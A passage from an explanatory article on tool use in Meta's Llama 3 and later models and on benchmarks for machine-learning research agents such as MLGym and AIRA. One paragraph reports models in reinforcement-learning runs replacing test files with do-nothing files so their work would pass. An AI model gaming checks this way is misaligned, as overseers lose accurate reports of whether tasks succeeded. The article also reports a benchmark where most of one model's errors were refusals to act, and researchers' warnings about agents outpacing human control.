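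Raileanu also writes that her team's research on agents enabled products with hundreds of millions of users. She names the Meta AI assistant, Data Analyst, AI Studio and an agent for advertisers. The Llama 3 paper doesn't connect the tool-use work to any of these products, so the claim rests on her word. The claim is plausible because Meta built the models for wide use, but the number covers everyone who used the products, including any users whose conversations never involved a tool call.

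### Llama models in realistic conversations

Benchmarks have become harder since 2024. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* that the first two versions of BFCL tested only single requests. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations of four tasks each, modelled on real user logs. Users in these conversations leave out details they mentioned earlier, combine several requests in one, and switch between giving tasks and chatting.

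Yu and colleagues tested 57 models, the newest from 2025. None completed all four tasks in more than 15% of conversations, although the best completed 61% of individual tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model in the Llama 3 family, completed 14.1% of individual tasks and did not complete all four in any conversation. The test did not include the 405B model.

The Llama result looks stranger when broken down by type of task. Llama 3.3 70B handled 52.7% of the tasks that needed no tool, but only 3.5% of those that needed a single call and none of those that needed several. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model of about the same size, handled 59.0% of the single-call tasks, and even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters handled 23.8%. Yu and colleagues classified 62% of the Llama model's errors as refusals to act.

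This is hard to reconcile with Llama 3's earlier scores on function calling. One possible explanation is a mismatch between the model and the scaffold, the software that presents the tools and reads the model's calls. Yu and colleagues used each model's own calling format, which should have reduced this risk, and they do not report such a fault. But scaffolds can change results greatly. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a 2026 lecture, Nathan Lambert describes an NVIDIA experiment in which the same model solved 3.8% of a set of programming tasks through one scaffold and 34.6% through another. The WildToolBench score is therefore good evidence that Llama 3.3 failed in this set-up, but weaker evidence about what the model could do in general.

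### The move to reinforcement learning

The Llama Team avoided the more complex forms of reinforcement learning because it considered them less stable and harder to scale. Other developers have since made reinforcement learning central to tool use. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which calls tools in the middle of its reasoning. He describes this as the ReAct pattern scaled up with reinforcement learning.

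In this kind of training, a model gets a task in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with real files and programs. It makes a series of tool calls, and automatic tests check whether it completed the task. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This method doesn't need people to compare individual messages, as Meta's annotators did, but developers have to build thousands of environments with reliable tests. The reward also gives little guidance about which step mattered, since a single result may be the only feedback on hundreds of thousands of tokens.

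Lambert reports results for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that suggest how much reinforcement learning can add to training on examples. It raised the model's score from 55.7% to 82.7% on a customer-service test and from 34.5% to 44.5% on command-line tasks, but only from 63.5% to 65.8% on a set of real software bugs.

Some of the improvement can come from the model adapting to a scaffold. In the NVIDIA experiment, training with the unfamiliar scaffold raised the model's score by 22.6 points, compared with 0.6 for the familiar one. Several developers now train their models with more than one scaffold for this reason.

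The Llama Team's worry about stability was reasonable. Lambert co-wrote TMax, a 2026 project that trained small models to work at the command line, and says that many of its training runs collapsed after about 300 steps until the researchers found fixes. One run for a 9-billion-parameter model took two to three days and cost about $3,150 for the sandboxes alone. Models also learned to cheat, in some cases by replacing the test files with files that did nothing so that their work would pass. Meta's annotators could have rejected such a message, but an automatic test rewards it unless someone notices the flaw.

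### Meta's models after Llama 3

Meta's current models belong to the new Muse family, from a newer division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, published in April 2026, describes the first of them as a reasoning model that can use tools and coordinate several agents. Raileanu had left Meta eleven months earlier.

The later releases emphasized agents even more. In July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced what the company called major gains in using tools and operating computers. In October, *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, again with agents as the main selling point.

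Muse Ember, which Meta released in November, is the smallest model in the family. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists tool calls first among the repetitive jobs the model is meant to do for agents. Meta estimates that Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a general index of model ability at about a third of the cost per task.

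## Agents that do machine-learning research

Meta trained Llama 3 to use tools on requests that take a few steps. Machine-learning research takes many more steps, because a researcher has to repeatedly change a program, train a model with it, check the score and decide what to try next. In February 2025, Nathani, Madaan and colleagues released *MLGym*, software that lets a language model work this way, with 13 tasks to test it on. Raileanu was the last author, a position usually given to the senior researcher.

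Nathani and colleagues write that language models with tools inspired the research agenda on agents. Raileanu, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote Toolformer, so this is partly the group's own view of how its work is connected.

### Six levels of research ability

MLGym comes with a scale for what an agent can do:

- **Level 0:** reproduce a published paper.
- **Level 1:** improve on a baseline, which is a working program that falls short of the best known result.
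- **Level 2:** match the best known result using only a description of the task and earlier papers.
- **Level 3:** invent a method that a leading conference would publish.
- **Level 4:** make a contribution that could win a best-paper award.
- **Level 5:** pursue a long-term research agenda, choosing the questions as well as answering them.

The 13 tasks test only Level 1. Three involve images, two involve language, and three involve reinforcement learning in small games and simulations. The other five involve predicting house prices, speeding up a solver for logic puzzles, and writing strategies for three games against an opponent whose code the agent can read.

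### One task from start to finish

In the CIFAR-10 task, the agent gets a program that sorts small pictures into ten classes with 49.7% accuracy, and it has 50 steps to raise the accuracy. At each step, the model writes a short comment and one command, and the software runs the command and returns the output, as in ReAct. The model sees only its five most recent exchanges.

Agents usually begin by looking through the folder and reading the baseline program. They then edit the program, train a new model for up to 30 minutes at a time, and write its predictions to a file. The agent can score the file any number of times with the "validate" command. The "submit" command scores it a final time and ends the run. If the agent never submits, the software submits the agent's latest version after step 50. The agent can read the scoring program but can't change it.

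Each of the five models attempted every task four times. Nathani and colleagues recorded the best score a model reached at any point and the best score among its final submissions, which could be quite different. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 84.0% on CIFAR-10 during one run, but its best final submission scored 75.8% because it failed to go back to the better program it had found.

In MLGym, "validate" returns the score on the test set. Researchers normally tune a model on separate validation data and keep the test set for the end, so that the final score shows how the model handles data that wasn't used to design it. The agents could tune directly on the test set, so their scores may be too high.

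### Comparing models across tasks

The tasks have different kinds of scores, such as accuracy, seconds and points in a game, so a plain average would mean little. MLGym instead compares each model with the best model on the same task. If higher scores are better, the ratio is

r = best model's score / this model's score

and if lower scores are better, the ratio is the other way up. The best model always has r = 1. On CIFAR-10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89.5% and GPT-4o reached 73.3%, so GPT-4o's ratio is 1.22. A model that fails to beat the baseline gets a ratio 5% worse than the baseline's own. Each model then has a curve,

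ρ(τ) = the share of tasks on which log₁₀ r ≤ τ

Since log₁₀ 1.22 is about 0.087, CIFAR-10 counts towards GPT-4o's curve once τ reaches 0.087. The curve rises early for a model that is close to the best on most tasks. A model's overall score, the AUP, is the area under its curve.

Ratios exaggerate differences between scores near zero. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, Llama 3.1 405B raised the average reward from −0.248 to 0.043. That is a real improvement, but Claude had the best score, 0.576, so the ratio of the best score to Llama's was more than 13.

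| Model | AUP, best attempt | AUP, final submission | CIFAR-10, best attempt | CIFAR-10, final submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.150 | 1.176 | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.142 | 1.135 | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.140 | 1.125 | 84.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.015 | 1.039 | 54.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.029 | 73.3% | 73.3% |

OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first, but Gemini reached 99% of o1-preview's best-attempt score at about a ninth of the cost. All five models used the same scaffold, so the differences in score come from the models.

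### Better settings but no new methods

The models' best attempts beat the baseline in 56 of the 65 combinations of model and task. The failures were mostly in image captioning and reinforcement learning. Three of the five models wrote captioning programs that did worse than the one they started from, and GPT-4o never produced a valid entry for the arcade game Breakout. About 75% of the errors that ended a run came from the scoring step, generally because the submission was missing or in the wrong format.

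The models usually improved results by finding better hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how fast a model learns. Nathani and colleagues found that the models produced no new hypotheses, algorithms, architectures or "substantial improvements".

This was a fair description of what the agents did, but the set-up gave them little chance to do more. Nathani and colleagues had built tools for searching the literature and keeping notes on earlier experiments, but left both out of the reported experiments. An agent with 50 steps, no access to papers and a view of only its last five exchanges will probably adjust settings, because that is the quickest way to a better score. In their detailed analysis, they counted commands and errors but not kinds of ideas, so their finding that the agents produced no new methods depends on their own reading of the runs.

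### Research as a search through programs

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a research agent matter most. The 25 authors came from FAIR, University College London and Örebro University in Sweden. They included Raileanu, who had left Meta before the study appeared in July 2025, and Nicola Cancedda, another Toolformer author. Five of the 25 had worked on MLGym.

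Toledo and colleagues used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a problem. An agent wins a bronze, silver or gold medal if its result passes the competition's threshold for that medal. They ran their agents on a 22-competition subset called MLE-bench Lite, with 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) for each attempt.

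They describe an agent as searching through a growing collection of programs, each a possible solution. A search policy selects which program to work on next, and operators produce new programs. The draft operator writes a program from scratch, debug repairs a broken one, improve changes a working one, and crossover combines two. Another operator, memory, determines which earlier attempts the language model sees. The model carries out every operator except memory.

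The agent cannot see the test score, so it estimates how good a program is by cross-validation. The program divides the training data into five parts, trains on four, measures its performance on the fifth, and repeats this until it has used each part once for measurement. The average of the five results is the program's validation score.

Toledo and colleagues compared three search policies. Greedy search always works on the program with the highest validation score. Evolutionary search keeps a small population, favours high scorers as parents and replaces the weakest programs with their offspring. Monte Carlo tree search arranges programs in a tree and moves down it from each program u to the child v with the highest value of

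Q(v) + c × √(log N(u) / (N(v) + ε))

Q(v) is the average score of the programs tried in v's branch, and N is the number of visits. The square root is large for branches the agent has rarely visited, so a higher c means more exploration. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

### Why better search alone did not help

The best earlier agent, AIDE, used greedy search. Toledo and colleagues kept its operators but replaced greedy search with tree search, setting the exploration constant c to 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The medal rate hardly changed. Evolutionary search did not improve it either, and removing AIDE's memory made almost no difference. A search policy that explores more is of little use if the operators keep producing similar programs.

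So the researchers rewrote the operators. The new prompts asked for simple solutions first and more advanced ones after several attempts. When drafting or improving, the model was given only other attempts that started from the same program, which encouraged it to try something different. When debugging, it was given the whole chain of earlier repairs so that it would not undo and redo the same change. The prompts also asked reasoning models to think at length, which doubled the amount of text they wrote, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

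With the DeepSeek R1 model and greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Adding tree search raised it to about 47%. The study's main reported result is an increase from 39.6% to 47.7%, most of which came from the operators.

The software environment the agent ran in mattered even more. AIDE with o1-preview had won medals in 35.2% of attempts in the original MLE-bench tests. In Toledo and colleagues' environment, AIRA-dojo, the same agent and model won medals in 45.9%, less than two points behind the new record. OpenAI withdrew o1-preview before Toledo and colleagues could try it with the new operators. They acknowledge that their results are within the margin of error of those of a rival system, R&D-Agent, so at best the two systems share the record.

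### The gap between validation and test scores

An agent that tries hundreds of programs and keeps the one with the highest validation score will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck. Toledo and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the final program by its test score instead, which raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the search policy. The agents had often found a medal-winning program but submitted a different one. Gemini did the same on CIFAR-10, though for another reason.

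For tree search and evolutionary search, the entire gap came from the choice of the final program. Using test scores throughout the search, rather than only for the final choice, brought no further benefit. Counting the best of the three programs with the highest validation scores added about 10 points.

The problem got worse in longer runs. In 90-hour runs, greedy search with the new operators peaked at about 53% and then declined, while its validation scores kept rising. Tree search began to decline after about 50 hours.

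Toledo and colleagues also ran R1 agents 20 times on each competition and showed that the ranking of agents could easily change with only a few runs. They recommend at least 10 runs. MLGym used four and reported the best result. Neither study could rule out that the models had seen similar tasks in training, and Kaggle competitions are widely discussed online. Toledo and colleagues presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

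### Simple search in 2026

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined the question about search more broadly in *FML-bench*. They ran six research agents on 18 tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each ran for 100 steps. The score is the improvement over a baseline as a share of the metric's full range.

Autoresearch, a greedy agent by Andrej Karpathy, keeps a change only if it raises the validation score. It averaged 0.192, while the best tree-search agent, version 2 of The AI Scientist, averaged 0.193. Greedy search did well where small changes often helped and stalled where they rarely did. An agent that started greedily and branched out once progress stopped did best, averaging 0.208.

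Toledo and colleagues' tree-search agent, AIRA, averaged 0.132 and had the lowest win rate against the others. Two of the 18 tasks account for about four fifths of its deficit to Autoresearch, but the win rate weights every task equally, so those two tasks alone don't explain the poor result. Zou and colleagues had removed each agent's own code editor and supporting software to make the comparison fair, and they say the results may understate what the full systems can do. That is a serious reservation, given how much AIRA-dojo's environment mattered in 2025. The near-tie between greedy and tree search still fits the 2025 result, where tree search added less than two points to greedy search with the same operators.

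*FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, found that agents that explored more broadly did better. In the later version, which has 18 tasks, the variety of an agent's solutions had no measurable connection with its score.

### How far the 2025 findings still hold

Members of the Meta group have since set harder tasks. Alisia Lupidi, a co-author of the MLE-bench study, is the first author of AIRS-Bench. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes the benchmark as 20 tasks taken from papers that reported the best results known at the time. Agents get 24 hours on one GPU and no baseline code, which is closer to MLGym's Level 2 than to its Level 1.

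*AIRA_2* (2026), a follow-up to the AIRA agents, reports scores above the published best on some of these tasks. On code generation, all three runs beat the published score of 0.187, averaging 0.231. An earlier greedy AIRA agent with GPT-5 had averaged 0.002. On code retrieval, no run reached the published score. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the new agent averaged 99.5%, compared with a published score of 96.2%, but *AIRA_2* warns that perfect scores usually come from "unfair solutions".

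Newer models account for much of the progress. When *MARS* (2026) reran AIRA-dojo, the medal rate was 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures are not comparable with those for MLE-bench Lite, because the rerun used what appear to be MLE-bench's hardest competitions. MLGym is now used to test agents trained to do research, as in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which uses all 13 tasks.

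MLGym's finding that agents make no substantial improvements is out of date for tasks with a clear score, since some runs in *AIRA_2* beat published results. The doubts it raised about original research have held up better. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

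Open-ended research is also hard to grade, because experienced researchers disagree about which ideas are good. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The risks the researchers named

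Nathani and colleagues expected research agents to bring large benefits, including faster progress in healthcare, climate science and AI safety. They also warned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the leading models faster than human researchers can. If people no longer understood the consequences of each advance, developers might build models capable of catastrophic harm before anyone knew how to secure and control them.

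Nathani and colleagues suggested that MLGym could help track this danger, for example as part of the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They thought a model that solves a substantial portion of the tasks can probably carry out many open-ended AI research tasks. Their own results make this doubtful. If solving a task means beating the baseline, the best models of early 2025 had already solved nearly all of them, yet the researchers found that these models produced no new methods. MLGym does not define a higher threshold that would count as a warning.

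Nathani and colleagues released MLGym openly so that outsiders, and not just the leading companies, could study the risk. But MLGym is also meant for training research agents, so the release helps people build the systems that pose the risk. They acknowledged the benchmark's limits and called for more tests, especially ones that resemble the daily work of people who train the most advanced models.
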